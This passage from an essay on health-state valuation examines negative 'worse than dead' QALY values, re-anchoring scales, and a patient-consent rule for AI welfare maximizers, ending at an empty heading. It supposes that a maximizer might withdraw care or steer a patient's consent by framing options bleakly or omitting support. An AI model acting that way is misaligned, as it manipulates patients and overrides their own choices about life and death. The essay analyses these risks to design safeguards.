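Sampson and colleagues want an anchor that is a state of health, can last for different lengths of time, is easy to understand and is worse than most other states. The worst state in the questionnaire meets these conditions and needs no extra survey question. The worst health imaginable would also rule out negative values, but each respondent would imagine something different. It is still a familiar anchor, since rating scales most often run from the worst to the best imaginable health, according to *Use of the visual analogue scale for health state valuation*.

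Another possible anchor is "a state of health as bad as being dead". Two small studies used this wording with ratings and got values similar to the usual ones, along with more usable answers, since many people refuse to rate "dead" itself. Respondents don't have to think about death directly, but zero still means as bad as being dead, so states rated worse than that keep their negative values.

Unconsciousness resembles being dead in that the person probably experiences little or nothing, but it can end. Respondents to the British survey of the 1990s ranked it above death on average. But the word covers very different conditions, and researchers don't know how much some unresponsive patients experience. One study of short illnesses used sleep as a stand-in for oblivion. Sleep is easy to imagine, but it may not be bad enough to serve as the bottom of a health scale.

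In *Testing “Pits” Time Trade-Off*, Liao, Yang and colleagues tested a task anchored on the "pits", the worst state. They asked 120 members of the public to value three pairs of states, where one state in each pair was plainly worse than the other. For the pair of severe states, 53% of answers passed a strict test of consistency, compared with 17% in the composite task. The gap was smaller on a looser test, at 83% to 78%. Respondents found the new task slightly less acceptable. Liao and colleagues still used the composite task to value the pits state itself, so that step still involved a comparison with being dead.

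ICECAP, a family of questionnaires about what people are able to do and be in their lives, already uses a scale that leaves out being dead. Its values run from no capabilities to full capabilities, and *Happy with Your Capabilities?* notes that this makes it unclear where being dead would lie. Health agencies have not followed this example. In the newest British table, 0 still means equivalent to death (ISPOR, *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?*, 2026).

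### Two kinds of scale

Celsius is an interval scale. The gap between 5°C and 20°C is the same as the gap between 20°C and 35°C, but 20°C is not four times as warm as 5°C, because 0°C is only the point where water freezes. Length is a ratio scale. Zero metres means no length at all, so 20 metres is four times 5 metres.

Sampson and colleagues argue that health values need only an interval scale, because evaluations compare gains. But a QALY multiplies the value by time, so moving zero can change which option ranks higher. The same can happen with hourly pay. A job paying £10 an hour for 40 hours brings in £400, and one paying £20 an hour for 25 hours brings in £500. Adding £10 to both rates keeps the gap between them at £10 an hour, but the longer job now brings in £800 and the shorter one £750.

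### Re-anchoring the British table

An analyst can move the worst state in the 1990s British table from −0.594 to 0, while keeping full health at 1, by adding 0.594 to each value and dividing the sum by 1.594. Alice's −0.1 becomes 0.494/1.594, or about 0.31, so her ten extra years change from a loss of 1 QALY to a gain of about 3.1.

| Change | QALYs with dead at 0 | QALYs with the worst state at 0 |
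|---|---|---|
| Ten extra years at −0.1 | −1 | 3.1 |
| Ten extra years at 0.2 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Ten existing years improved from 0.2 to 0.6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| One existing year improved from −0.594 to 1 | 1.594 | 1 |
| One extra year in full health | 1 | 1 |

Treatments that don't change length of life keep their ranking relative to each other, because their gains all shrink by 37%. Relief for the sickest patients therefore keeps its place among them, which it would lose under a zero floor. Restoring someone in the worst state to full health for a year no longer counts for more than saving a healthy person's life for a year. But ten extra years of life at 0.2 used to be worth half as much as raising ten years from 0.2 to 0.6, and are now worth twice as much.

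A life's new total is its old total plus 0.594 for every year lived, all divided by 1.594. If a health service multiplied what it pays per QALY by 1.594, improvements in quality would be as cost-effective as they are now, but every added year of life would count for 0.594 more than it does today, whatever the patient's health.

Without such a rise, patients whose treatments don't prolong life would lose most. Many of them are already worse off because of Britain's change of value set. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) identifies 29 treatments of this kind among 214 recent appraisals, in addition to those that Biz and colleagues examined.

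### The reply from the zero condition

The main defence of using death as the anchor starts from the zero condition, the principle that zero years in one health state are as good as zero years in any other. In *The Zero-Condition*, Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998) showed that this condition and risk neutrality about length of life together imply the QALY formula for people who follow expected utility theory and stay in one health state until they die.

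Let *U* be how good it is for someone to live *T* years in a state and then die. Risk neutrality makes *U* linear in *T* for each state, so *U* = *a* + *vT*, where *a* and *v* could differ between states. The zero condition requires *U* to be the same for every state when *T* is 0, so *a* is the same for all of them. An analyst can set *a* to 0, which leaves *U* = *vT*. The slope *v* is positive if the person wants more time in the state and negative if they want less.

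This helps explain why the two sides misunderstand each other. An analyst may add a constant to *U*, the total for a whole life, because every life gains the same amount and no choice changes. Adding a constant *c* to *v*, the value of a year, adds *cT* to a life of *T* years, which can change choices between lives of different lengths. Totals for whole lives can therefore be on an interval scale, but the value of a year can't be if the totals are to match people's preferences about length of life.

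In *Setting Dead at Zero*, Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2018) conclude that the value of a year must be measured on a ratio scale with dead at 0. They argue that the position of dead matters because it determines how an evaluation weighs saving lives against improving them. The main reason for putting dead at 0, according to their institute, Radboudumc (2018), is that a formula that multiplies quality by time needs one state whose duration makes no difference, and only dead qualifies. The claim that only dead qualifies is slightly too strong, since Miyamoto and colleagues also allow for states of illness that a person finds exactly as good as being dead.

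Sampson and colleagues answer that we can know the dead get 0 QALYs without asking respondents about being dead. They are right that the zero condition alone doesn't determine where the scale's zero lies, because the formula (*v* + *c*)*T* also gives 0 when *T* is 0, whatever *c* is. Whether people want more or less time in a state determines the zero. If someone would rather spend two years in a state than ten, giving it a positive value contradicts that preference. In their 2024 version, Sampson and colleagues propose treating QALYs as the basic unit and deriving the values from them, but defining a QALY still requires some rate for trading length of life against quality.

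Schneider (2020) found a mistake in one of Roudijk and colleagues' arguments in *Setting Dead at Zero?*. Their example compares two lives worth 17 QALYs each. One is 10 years in full health and 10 at 0.7, and the other is 15 years in full health and 5 at 0.4. Adding 2 years to every duration seems to break the tie, with totals of 20.4 and 19.8. But the first life also contains zero years at 0.4, and the second contains zero years at 0.7. If those zeros also become 2, both totals are 21.2.

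The correction doesn't rescue the new scale, because both of these lives last 20 years. On the old scale, the first life ties with 17 years in full health, since each is worth 17 QALYs. With the worst British state set to 0, the 20-year life is worth 18.1 and the 17-year life is still worth 17. The two lives tie again only if the three missing years count as time spent dead at 0.37, the new scale's equivalent of the old zero. Schneider would allow a score other than 0 for dead, since an analyst can include it on both sides of a comparison. But then Alice's extra years, at 0.31, are again worse than being dead. Re-anchoring helps her only if dead stays at 0 while the score for every state of illness rises, and that is an ethical decision to give more weight to length of life.

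### A system that affects how long people live

Sampson and colleagues say that the line between better and worse than dead matters only if it implies that someone should be allowed to die. They would leave such decisions to ethics, which covers a person's right to end their own life and a doctor's moral duties. That can work for an agency choosing between treatments. But a maximizer acts only on the total, so the scale's zero point determines how it trades length of life against quality. Adding a constant to the reward a learning system gets at each step raises a similar problem.

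With the worst state at 0, an extra year of life never lowers the total, so the maximizer has no reason to shorten a patient's life to improve that patient's own score. But it may err by prolonging life in very poor health. A state at −0.5 on the old British scale gets about 0.06 on the new one, so 17 years in it count as much as one year in full health. The maximizer would choose 20 such years over one healthy year, even if the patient had clearly said they wanted the opposite.

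Restricting the new values to choices that don't affect survival would avoid this, but many treatments meant to improve quality of life carry some risk of death. Suppose a patient expects to live ten years at a quality of 0.2, and an operation would raise this to 0.3 but carries a 20% risk of dying immediately. If being dead is set at 0, the operation scores 2.4 QALYs, compared with 2 without it. If the worst state is set at 0 instead, the operation scores 4.5, compared with 5 without it, so the maximizer would reject it.

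The new zero would also depend on what the questionnaire covers. Suppose its designers added a level for pain so extreme that the worst state fell to −2 on the old scale. If that state became 0, Alice's ten years would rise from 3.1 QALYs to 6.3, and the gain from improving health from 0.2 to 0.6 would fall from 2.5 QALYs to 1.3, even though nobody's health or preferences had changed.

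## The case for leaving life-and-death choices to the person concerned

The three views so far all concern what number to assign to an extra year of severe illness. Supporters of the fourth view would use negative values to guide a living patient's care, but would never use any score to decide whether someone lives. When one option carries a higher risk of death than another, they would leave the choice to the patient. A system could take the riskier option only with the patient's informed and lasting agreement.

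This division of work makes mathematical sense. The position of zero affects which option ranks higher only when the options differ in length of life, and this view leaves those choices to the patient.

### Support from medicine and economics

Medicine already works roughly like this. Doctors compare treatments by their average results, but a competent adult can refuse any of them, even one that would save their life. Schneider also relies on that right, but his published paper supports only half of the fourth view. He concedes that his argument may not apply to treatments that mainly affect quality of life, yet he still wants evaluations to stop using negative values, partly because their overall effect is hard to work out when a treatment changes both the quality and length of life.

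Sampson and colleagues leave decisions about letting someone die to ethics, and they give a reason why the size of a negative value should not affect those decisions. If a value below zero meant that a person may be allowed to die, it would make no difference whether the value was −0.1 or −0.5, because permission is either given or not. They also question whether death should ever be the preferred outcome in a decision society makes.

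### What AI developers' rules say

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its AI models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, announcing the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

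*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about people who might change their minds on reflection. The model may point out something they have overlooked, but it must not treat its forecast of their eventual choice as a choice they have made. In a hospital, even an accurate prediction that a patient will refuse treatment would not count as a refusal.

OpenAI doesn't want its models to be general welfare maximizers either. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the models should not autonomously pursue the goal of benefiting humanity.

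Respect for users' choices has limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version before its reorganization, describes requests for self-harm instructions as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. Models should follow users' instructions except in categories that require a refusal or a safer kind of answer. Mowshowitz finds the document's red lines unchanged in the new version. Likewise, under the consent rule, a patient's agreement can remove an objection to a risky treatment, but it doesn't oblige a system to do anything that hastens death or give it a reason to seek such agreement.

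Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as putting more weight on character and virtue than on rules of action. A consent requirement fits more easily into a set of rules, which can specify exactly when a model must stop and ask for consent.

Neither approach makes a chatbot a good judge of consent. Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die needs support and contact with people who can help, and nobody should treat the message as an informed and lasting decision. In August 2026 the AI evaluator Transluce published a test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled when the signs were less clear, such as in role-play about suicide. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots spot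 distress well but frequently fail to refer people to help.

### The rule as a constraint

Suppose a system has several options for one patient. Let *S*(*a*, *t*) be the chance that the patient is alive at time *t* under option *a*, and let *Q*(*a*) be the option's expected QALYs, with negative values included. The simplest version of the rule compares each option with the patient's present care, *a*₀. The system picks the option with the highest *Q*(*a*) among those that meet at least one of two conditions:

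- *S*(*a*, *t*) is at least as high as *S*(*a*₀, *t*) at every time *t*.
- The patient has given informed and stable consent to *a*.

Consent is informed if the patient knows the alternatives, including relief and practical support, and stable if the patient gives the same answer over time.

The conditions limit which options the system may consider, no matter how many QALYs an exception would gain. A penalty would be weaker, because if a designer subtracted 50 QALYs for every risk the person hadn't consented to, the system would still take the risk whenever it expected to gain more than 50.

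However, this version doesn't protect Alice. Her present care is the baseline, so it can't count as raising her risk of death, and the rule allows it. Its total of −1 is also higher than the new treatment's −2, so the system would withhold ten extra years from her without breaking the rule.

The remedy is to compare each option with all the others available. An option then needs the patient's consent if any other option would give her a better chance of being alive at any time. Alice goes without the new treatment only if she declines it. If two options both pass this stricter test without consent, they must offer the same survival, so *Q* measures only the difference in quality between them. When survival differs, the patient chooses, and she can refuse even the treatment that offers the longest life.

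### One patient under each rule

A hypothetical patient can expect five more years at −0.1. One treatment would give her ten years in the same state, and another would give her four years at 0.3. The table also includes withdrawing her current treatment, which would give her no more years.

| Option | Values unchanged (total) | Zero floor (gain over no change) | Equal value of life (gain over no change) | Worst state at 0 (total) | Consent rule |
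|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change: 5 years at −0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | Only if she declines the longer life |
| Longer life: 10 years at −0.1 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 3.1 | Offer it |
| Better health: 4 years at 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 | Only if she accepts a shorter life |
| Treatment withdrawn | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | Only if she refuses treatment herself |

The better-health treatment raises four of her five years by 0.4 each, a gain of 1.6. The zero floor deducts nothing for the year she loses, while equal value of life deducts 1.

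With unchanged values, a maximizer would choose the treatment that improves her health. If that treatment weren't available, it would withdraw her care, since death's value of 0 is higher than −0.5 or −1. With a zero floor, the maximizer would still choose the treatment, but without it the other three options would tie. The maximizer would then have no reason to prefer her survival, and would withdraw her care if doing so saved any money.

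Equal value of life and the re-anchored scale both favour the longer life and protect her from neglect. But a maximizer using either would choose ten years at −0.1 even if she had clearly said she would rather have four better years. Equal value of life would also count her refusal of treatment as a loss of 5, which would give a maximizer a reason to wear down her resistance.

Under the consent rule, her doctors would ask her whether she wants the treatment that could double her remaining time, and whether she would accept fewer years for much better health. She can answer both questions without saying whether she would rather be dead. If she wanted no further treatment, they would first make sure that she had been offered relief and support, that she understood what she was refusing, and that her wish lasted. The rule's drawback is that it provides no ranking of these options until she answers.

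A maximizer bound by this rule would also have a reason to steer her answer, because her consent would allow options with higher totals. It could describe the longer life in bleak terms or leave out support that would make it easier. Stainton notes that existing checks on requests for assisted dying focus mostly on direct pressure, usually from relatives, and have trouble detecting influence from within the health system. He favours a wider assessment that examines whether isolation or missing support lies behind the request. The same reasoning suggests that a system shouldn't ask for the patient's consent if its score depends on her answer.

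### Ordinary risks and pain relief

Almost every treatment changes the risk of death at least slightly. An operation may raise it this month and lower it over the next five years, so neither having the operation nor avoiding it passes the stricter test. In such cases the system should ask the patient, as surgeons already do. But a system that had to ask about every tiny risk in routine care would exhaust its patients.

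A designer could exempt risks below some threshold, such as 1 in 1,000. A maximizer might then find many options just under it, and a hundred such risks add up to a nearly 10% chance of death, so the designer would have to limit the total risk as well. The exempted risks should also count against an option. Otherwise, the system would still score each one as a small gain for any patient whose health state has a negative value.

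Some pain relief may also shorten life. The doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle in medical ethics, allows a doctor to give it if the aim is relief and the earlier death is neither the aim nor the means. A maximizer that uses negative values ignores these conditions. Suppose two drugs would each raise a dying patient's state from −0.5 to −0.2, but she would live ten weeks on the first and eight on the second. Multiplying −0.2 by the number of weeks gives totals of −2 and −1.6. The maximizer would choose the second drug only because she would die sooner, since both drugs relieve her pain equally.

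The consent rule removes that error, but read strictly, it would deny a patient relief if only the second drug is available and she is in too much pain to decide. Doctors can avoid some of these cases by asking patients in advance. For the rest, the rule needs an exception that lets a doctor decide whether to give the drug for relief, without ever counting the shorter life in its favour.

Many people also think it is worse to hasten a death than to fail to prevent one. The stricter test does not make this distinction, because withholding a treatment and withdrawing it both leave the patient with a lower chance of survival than treatment would. This is probably an advantage for an AI system. OpenAI's 2025 rules required models to default to inaction when two of their highest-level principles conflict. That default is reasonable for a chatbot, but a system that manages prescriptions can end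 a treatment by doing nothing.

### Patients who can't be asked

Infants and unconscious patients can't consent. Schneider's question about what they would have decided has an answer in principle for patients who were once able to consent, and an advance directive may record it, but infants have never had a view on the matter.

Other people's judgements are a poor substitute for the person's own. Stainton cites a review of research finding that health professionals often rate disabled people's quality of life lower than the general public does. He also describes a Dutch review of 22 decisions to end the lives of newborns with spina bifida. The doctors relied on predictions about the children's later lives, such as pain and dependence. In 13 cases they also cited a long life expectancy as a consideration because they expected the burden to last longer, which is the same reasoning as the sign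 rule but without a value set.

A cautious version of the consent rule would have the system keep patients who can't consent, such as infants, alive and comfortable by default, and leave any other decision to the family, doctors and courts. This could prolong severe suffering in someone who can't ask for it to stop. Supporters can partly answer this objection, because the negative value of the patient's health state would still give the system a strong reason to relieve the suffering, and the family, doctors and courts could still end a treatment that did more harm than good. But they would have to decide without knowing the patient's wishes, so for infants the rule would only determine who makes the decision.

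### Budgets

The rule can't govern a health budget. If a city moves money from ambulances to pain clinics, some people will probably die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody can identify them in advance to ask them. If everyone at risk had a veto, the city could never move money from prolonging life to relieving pain.

Officials therefore still need to put a value on extra years of life, and the other three views disagree about what it should be. Schneider accepts that a health service might reasonably decline to pay for a costly treatment for Alice. Supporters of the consent rule can agree, provided that no budget counts an earlier death as a gain in itself. Under that condition, the value of added years can't fall below zero. Anyone who wants officials to prefer survival when costs are equal must set the minimum above zero.

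### Asking through a personal value set

For choices about one patient, a doctor could use the patient's own values instead of the public's. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* (Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput, 2026) describes a prototype spreadsheet for use during a consultation. The patient places slight, moderate and severe problems on a line between none and extreme, and rates how important it is to avoid the worst level of each EQ-5D item. The spreadsheet then calculates that patient's value for any of the 3,125 health states. The doctor enters the state each treatment would probably lead to, and the patient sees their own values beside the public's.

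There is good reason to ask each person what they would want. Dowie and colleagues cite a British study that used a similar online tool, in which characteristics such as age, religion and parenthood together explained only 8% of the variation in people's preferences. An AI system that inferred a patient's values from such characteristics would often be wrong.

In their worked example, a patient with severe depression has a current value of 0.63. This would fall to 0.54 without treatment, fall to 0.60 with medication because of side effects, and rise to 0.69 with talking therapy. Therapy scores highest by the patient's own values, and no option affects length of life, so the consent rule allows the options to be ranked by score.

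In the spreadsheet, the patient also rates on a seven-point scale how strongly they prefer the worst state to being dead, or being dead to the worst state. This rating rescales all the other values but never changes the order of the four outcomes. The figures above are for a patient who very strongly prefers being dead to the worst state. With no preference either way, therapy would score 0.78 and no treatment 0.68. With a very strong preference for living, the scores would be 0.83 and 0.75.

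Dowie and colleagues defend the question because it shows how much a patient values their health in absolute terms. They argue that a rise from 0.63 to 0.69 will appeal more than one from 0.80 to 0.83. But the patient's preferences among the living states are the same in both cases, and only the scale has stretched. When survival isn't at stake, a doctor could leave the question out and reach the same ranking, sparing a depressed patient from answering it.

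When survival is at stake, a single answer has too much influence. For this patient, state 44444, with severe problems on every item, has a value of 0 at one end of the seven-point scale and 0.46 at the other. Ten more years in that state would be worth nothing or 4.6 QALYs depending on one day's answer, possibly given during an episode of depression. The designers also chose the range of the scale, so the worst state can't fall below −0.43 however strongly the patient feels. They have tried the tool only informally, with colleagues and friends, and present it as a basis for discussion before a clinical trial. A doctor who needs to know whether a patient wants a life-extending treatment would learn more by asking about that treatment.

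## What people mean when they say they would rather be dead

When a respondent values a health state at −0.8, the minus sign means they would rather be dead than live in it, and the 0.8 seems to show how strongly they feel. The argument from relief needs the size of the number to be reliable, because otherwise a system can't tell a large improvement below zero from a small one. In practice, we can learn very little from the size of a negative value about how bad the state is, and respondents often rate a state below zero for reasons that go beyond their own health.

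### Negative answers and severity

Researchers can check survey answers against a severity score. They count how many levels each item lies below "no problems" and add these up, so full health scores 0 and the worst state in the EQ-5D-5L scores 20. State 52331, for example, scores 9. States with higher scores should generally get lower values.

In 2019, Gandhi, Rand and Luo, in *Valuation of Health States Considered to Be Worse Than Death*, applied this check to national surveys from Singapore, the Netherlands, China, Thailand and Canada, analysing positive and negative answers separately. In the Singapore survey of 1,000 people, 32.6% of answers were negative. The average positive answer fell from 0.89 for the mildest states to 0.21 for the most severe, with a correlation of −0.614 between value and severity. For negative answers, the correlation was practically zero (−0.016), and the average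 rose slightly with severity, from −0.98 to −0.89. The other four countries gave similar results.

Averages so close to −1 mean that most of the negative answers were −1, the lowest value allowed. Such an answer shows that the person considers the state worse than death, but gives little information about how much worse. If someone gives −1 both to a state with severe pain and to one with extreme pain, the analyst can't tell how much worse the second seems to them.

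National averages still fall as states get worse, partly because more people rate the worse states below dead. In the Irish survey behind *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states*, the chance of a state being rated worse than dead rose with the severity of its problems, above all for pain and for anxiety or depression. If everyone who rates a state worse than dead values it at −0.9 and everyone else values it at 0.3, a state that 40% rate worse than dead averages −0.18, and one that 60% rate worse than dead averages −0.42. A maximizer would treat the second state as more than twice as far below dead as the first, although the only difference is that another fifth of the respondents rated it worse than dead.

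Other people won't rate any state below zero. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* reports that some respondents in the English survey gave 0 to several states, including the worst one. They may not believe that any state could be worse than dead. Their zeros don't show how bad they think these states are either.

### Does the mix of respondents explain it?

Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, argue that Gandhi and colleagues produced the flat pattern by analysing negative answers separately. People differ in how severe a state must be before they rate it below dead, so more people give negative answers for a very severe state than for a milder one. The additional people rate the very severe state only just below zero.

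For example, one person values a severe state at −0.4 and a worse state at −0.7, while another values them at 0.2 and −0.1. Both rate the worse state 0.3 lower, but the average of the negative answers is −0.4 for each state, because it includes the second person's answer only for the worse state.

To test this explanation, Roudijk and colleagues used the answers of 983 people in the Dutch survey. When pooled, the negative answers again showed no link with severity. The researchers then fitted a separate line to each person's ten answers, positive and negative. Most lines sloped downwards, and they were steeper for people who gave more negative answers. The researchers reasoned that these people should have had flatter lines if negative answers were just noise.

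Jakubczyk (2023), in *Re-revisiting the Utilities of Health States Worse than Dead*, showed that this test can't establish whether negative values reflect severity. Jakubczyk randomly shuffled the negative values in answers from 1,510 people in the Polish survey, which removed any link between those values and severity. The method of Roudijk and colleagues still gave the same results, because the line fitted to each person's answers starts near 1 for mild states, and negative values for severe states pull it down whatever their exact size.

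Jakubczyk then replaced the real negative answers with simulated ones that tracked severity for each person. A significant correlation appeared in the pooled data even though the mix of respondents still changed from state to state, so a changing mix doesn't hide a real link. The most likely reason for the missing correlation is that the standard task doesn't measure how far below zero a state falls. Roudijk and colleagues defend the task but also say it is "unclear what negative utilities represent", because the floor of −1 depends on an arbitrary length of lead time.

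### The question about immediate death

The floor of −1 is another possible explanation. *Making Composite Time Trade-Off Sensitive for Worse-than-Dead Health States* (2025) reports an experiment that tested it and two others. In online interviews, 480 people valued 12 states each, using one of four versions of the task. The first was the standard composite task. The second left out the question that sorts states into better and worse than dead by asking people to choose between dying immediately and living 10 years in the state. The third allowed values below −1, and the fourth started the lead-time questions at a random negative value.

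Only the second version produced negative answers that fell significantly as states got worse. Lowering the floor wasn't enough.

| | Standard task | Without the question about immediate death |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers below zero | 26.3% | 46.5% |
| Average negative answer | −0.752 | −0.571 |
| Estimated value of the worst state | −0.406 | −0.486 |

One explanation is that many people refuse on principle to choose immediate death, while those who do choose it feel committed and then trade away almost everything. When people aren't asked whether they would choose immediate death, more of them give ratings below zero, but the ratings are less negative.

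Interviewers got a better measure of how much worse than death a state is when they left out the question that made people choose between the state and death. But leaving it out also raised the share of negative answers by 20 percentage points, and it isn't clear from the experiment which version is right. People who aren't asked to choose may give a negative value without realizing it, while those who are asked may be reacting to the idea of choosing death rather than to the state. *Assessing a dire fate* (2025) found a similar trade-off. Using a single procedure for all states made negative values follow severity, in both time trade-off and the standard gamble, but using lead time throughout also led to more states being rated negative and to lower values.

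An earlier experiment, *Modifying the Composite Time Trade-Off Method to Improve Its Discriminatory Power*, had more success with changes to the task. In 2021, 478 students each valued ten health states in online interviews, using either the standard task or one of two modified versions. In both modified versions, negative values were lower for more severe states, as they should be. But the average value of the worst state was −2.15 in one and −2.52 in the other, compared with −0.53 in the standard task. Students also found the modified versions harder and gave more inconsistent answers. A maximizer using −2.52 would count an extra year in the worst state as nearly five times as great a loss as a maximizer using −0.53 would.

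Removing death from the task also seems to help. When Liao and colleagues tested the version anchored on the worst state, people on average valued the plainly worse of two severe states below the other. In the standard task, they valued it slightly above the other.

A more cautious approach is to use only the fact that an answer is negative and ignore its size. Yang, Rand and Luo, in *Censoring Time Trade-Off Values at 0 Versus −1*, treated every negative answer as meaning only "below zero", much as Manski and Mullahy did when they calculated medians. Their model fitted better and had fewer logical inconsistencies, but it gave higher values than a model that treated only answers of −1 this way. After rescaling, the two sets of values agreed almost perfectly. The choice of model therefore matters little for comparing health states with one another, but a good deal for deciding which are worse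 than dead.

### Concern for family

A negative value would still be useful if it reflected how people expect to feel in a health state. *Who prefers death to life in composite time trade-off interviews, and why?* asked 500 adults in Singapore to value 20 states each and explain their answers. It reports that 33.0% of participants gave a negative value and 16.1% gave −1, but these are probably percentages of answers, because the average participant gave 6.6 negative answers out of 20, including 3.22 at −1. When interviewers asked directly, 79.0% of participants said they would prefer death to living with severely impaired health.

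Given a list of possible considerations, 89.0% said physical burden had influenced their choices, 83.2% said mental burden, 78.8% financial burden and 71.2% medical costs. In their own words, people aged 21 to 44 mentioned pain and discomfort most often (20%, compared with 14% for burdens on their family). Older people mentioned burdening family and friends more often than pain, by 20% to 19% among those aged 45 to 64 and by 20% to 16% among those aged 65 or over. A 46-year-old man said, "The cost of treatment can burden my family."

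The interviewers asked about all the valuations together, so we can't tell exactly how much these worries contributed to the negative ones. Respondents were also guessing how their families would feel, and nobody asked the families. The researchers recommend more long-term care, financial help and mental-health support for carers, which they think might reduce the number of extreme negative answers.

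For a smaller study, *How Do Individuals Value Worse-Than-Dead EQ-5D-5L Health States*, Liao, Yang and colleagues interviewed 19 people in Singapore who had rated at least one state as worse than dead. These participants too gave a mixture of reasons, including the state and how long it lasted, their beliefs and circumstances, and the consequences of being ill. Most weighed these carefully. Some took shortcuts, such as ignoring part of the description, going with their first feeling, or rejecting a state because of a single problem. Several had trouble imagining the states or following the switch to lead time.

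A QALY calculation treats the value of a health state as how good a year in it is for the person living it. If respondents are also thinking of their families, the number partly measures other people's welfare, and a broad welfare optimizer might count the same harm twice. Say a respondent would value a state at 0.2 for their own sake, but answers −0.3 because they think a year in it would reduce their family's welfare by 0.5. If the optimizer takes −0.3 as the patient's own welfare and then subtracts the family's loss, it gets −0.8. It would also apply the −0.3 to patients whose care is fully funded, or whose relatives are glad to look after them.

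### Expecting poor care

The EQ-5D describes a person's problems but not the help they get, so respondents have to imagine the help themselves. The palliative-care experiment in *Does context matter?* compared four scenarios, which combined a life expectancy of three months or two years with limited or adequate support. Across the two life expectancies, limited support significantly changed how people in Australia, Ireland and the UK ranked death against the health states, but adequate support did not. When people imagined having three months to live with limited support, the share of states rated worse than death at least doubled in all three countries.

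The four scenarios had less consistent effects when examined one at a time. In Ireland, two years with limited support had a significant effect on the ranking of death, but three months did not. The researchers suggest that two years without enough help may have seemed like prolonged suffering.

Some negative values may therefore reflect an expectation of poor care. That would be a bad reason for a maximizer to prefer a shorter life, because better care could remove the problem. Cutting support for patients in these states because their extra years score below zero would be even worse, since it would create the conditions that respondents feared.

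### Beliefs and interviewers

Moral views affect the answers too. The Irish researchers asked 160 of the survey's respondents whether a doctor should be allowed to end the life of a patient who has a painful, incurable disease and asks to die. Three quarters said yes, and they were more likely than the others to rate states as worse than dead. People who attended religious services every week were less likely to say yes, though over 40% did. The researchers assumed in their statistical model that religious attendance affects ratings only through views on euthanasia, so their results can't show whether faith also has a direct effect.

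Barry and colleagues also describe studies from the Netherlands and Norway in which supporters of euthanasia gave up more time. In a Polish study, people who believed in an afterlife were less likely to give up time than those who didn't. Someone who thinks choosing death is wrong may refuse to rate a health state below zero, however much suffering they expect. If a country became more accepting of euthanasia, its values for severe illness could fall without any patient feeling worse. Barry and colleagues note that such beliefs may affect how often a country needs to update its value set.

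Interviewers can also affect how many negative answers people give, as the early composite surveys showed. In the recent Singapore study, the number of negative answers varied somewhat between interviewers, but the association was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for other factors. *Health state utilities for beta-thalassemia*, based on 200 interviews about an inherited blood disorder, found no substantial effect of interviewers on negative values, but most of its participants rated all the states as better than dead, so there were few negative answers to compare.

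### How long a state seems bearable

Some people would accept a severe state for a while but not for ten years. Economists call this limit the maximal endurable time. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* reports on interviews with Australian adults about how they chose between lives of different length and quality. In their choices or explanations, almost half preferred a poor state to immediate death, but also preferred a shorter time in it to a longer one. One said they could "soldier on" for a short period. For very poor states, the maximal endurable time ranged from three months to two years. Interviews like these can't show how common this pattern is in the population.

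A single value per year can't represent such a preference, because it makes extra time either always good or always bad. If a respondent's first year in a state adds 0.5 to the total and each later year takes away 0.2, ten years come to 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, and the standard task gives the state a value of −0.13 a year. A maximizer that applied this value to a patient with one year to live would count that year as a loss of 0.13, though the respondent would count it as a gain of 0.5. *A Head-On Ordinal Comparison of the Composite Time Trade-Off* points out that current time trade-off methods have trouble detecting preferences of this kind.

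Short periods of severe illness don't always deserve higher values. The palliative-care researchers found that people rated more states worse than death when they imagined having three months to live than when they imagined having two years. A terminal illness changes much more than the length of time in a state, so both findings can be right. But they mean we can't safely use a value based on ten years to decide about a patient's last months.

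### Choosing for a child

Shah and colleagues found that people are less willing to give up years of life when the life is a child's. In their time trade-off, the share who rated the worst state better than dead was 23% when respondents considered their own health and 42% when they considered a 10-year-old's. On the rating scale, the shares were 37% and 70%. The children's questionnaire describes some of the worst problems in milder words, which may explain part of the difference.

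Hoogenboom and Lipman (2025), in *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, avoided that problem by using the children's questionnaire for both perspectives. They interviewed 100 adults in Britain, who each valued six states for themselves and for a child. Respondents gave the lowest possible value 43 times for themselves and 26 times for a child. The negative answers again hardly differed between states.

Interviews suggest that the higher values come partly from discomfort with the choice. Participants in *‘Like holding the axe on who should live or not’*, a Swedish study of ten adults and ten adolescents, were reluctant to give up a child's years and questioned who had the right to value a child's health. *Comparing heuristic valuation processes* quotes people who found it "horrible" to decide for a 10-year-old, even though they badly wanted to prevent children from suffering. Some of this discomfort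 may be specific to children, but a welfare-optimizing AI always chooses for someone else, using answers from people who were mostly choosing for themselves.

Hoogenboom and Lipman tested whether the gap came from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Loss-averse respondents give up fewer years than they otherwise would, which makes their values too high. The researchers measured each person's loss aversion with gambles over years of life. On average, people gave losses about twice the weight of gains, and this ratio was similar for both perspectives, so loss aversion didn't explain the gap.

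Correcting for loss aversion, however, changed the values substantially. The correction multiplies each negative answer by the person's loss-aversion factor and shrinks the positive ones. With a factor of 2, an answer of −0.5 becomes −1, and an answer of 0.7 becomes about 0.54. This can turn a positive average negative even though no individual answer changes sign. When respondents thought of their own health, the average for the second-worst state in the study fell from 0.03 to −0.79. The corrected figures varied widely between people, and the researchers don't know whether anyone should use them in practice. Still, a plausible assumption about how people make choices can easily change whether a state is rated better or worse than death.

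### Language models as survey respondents

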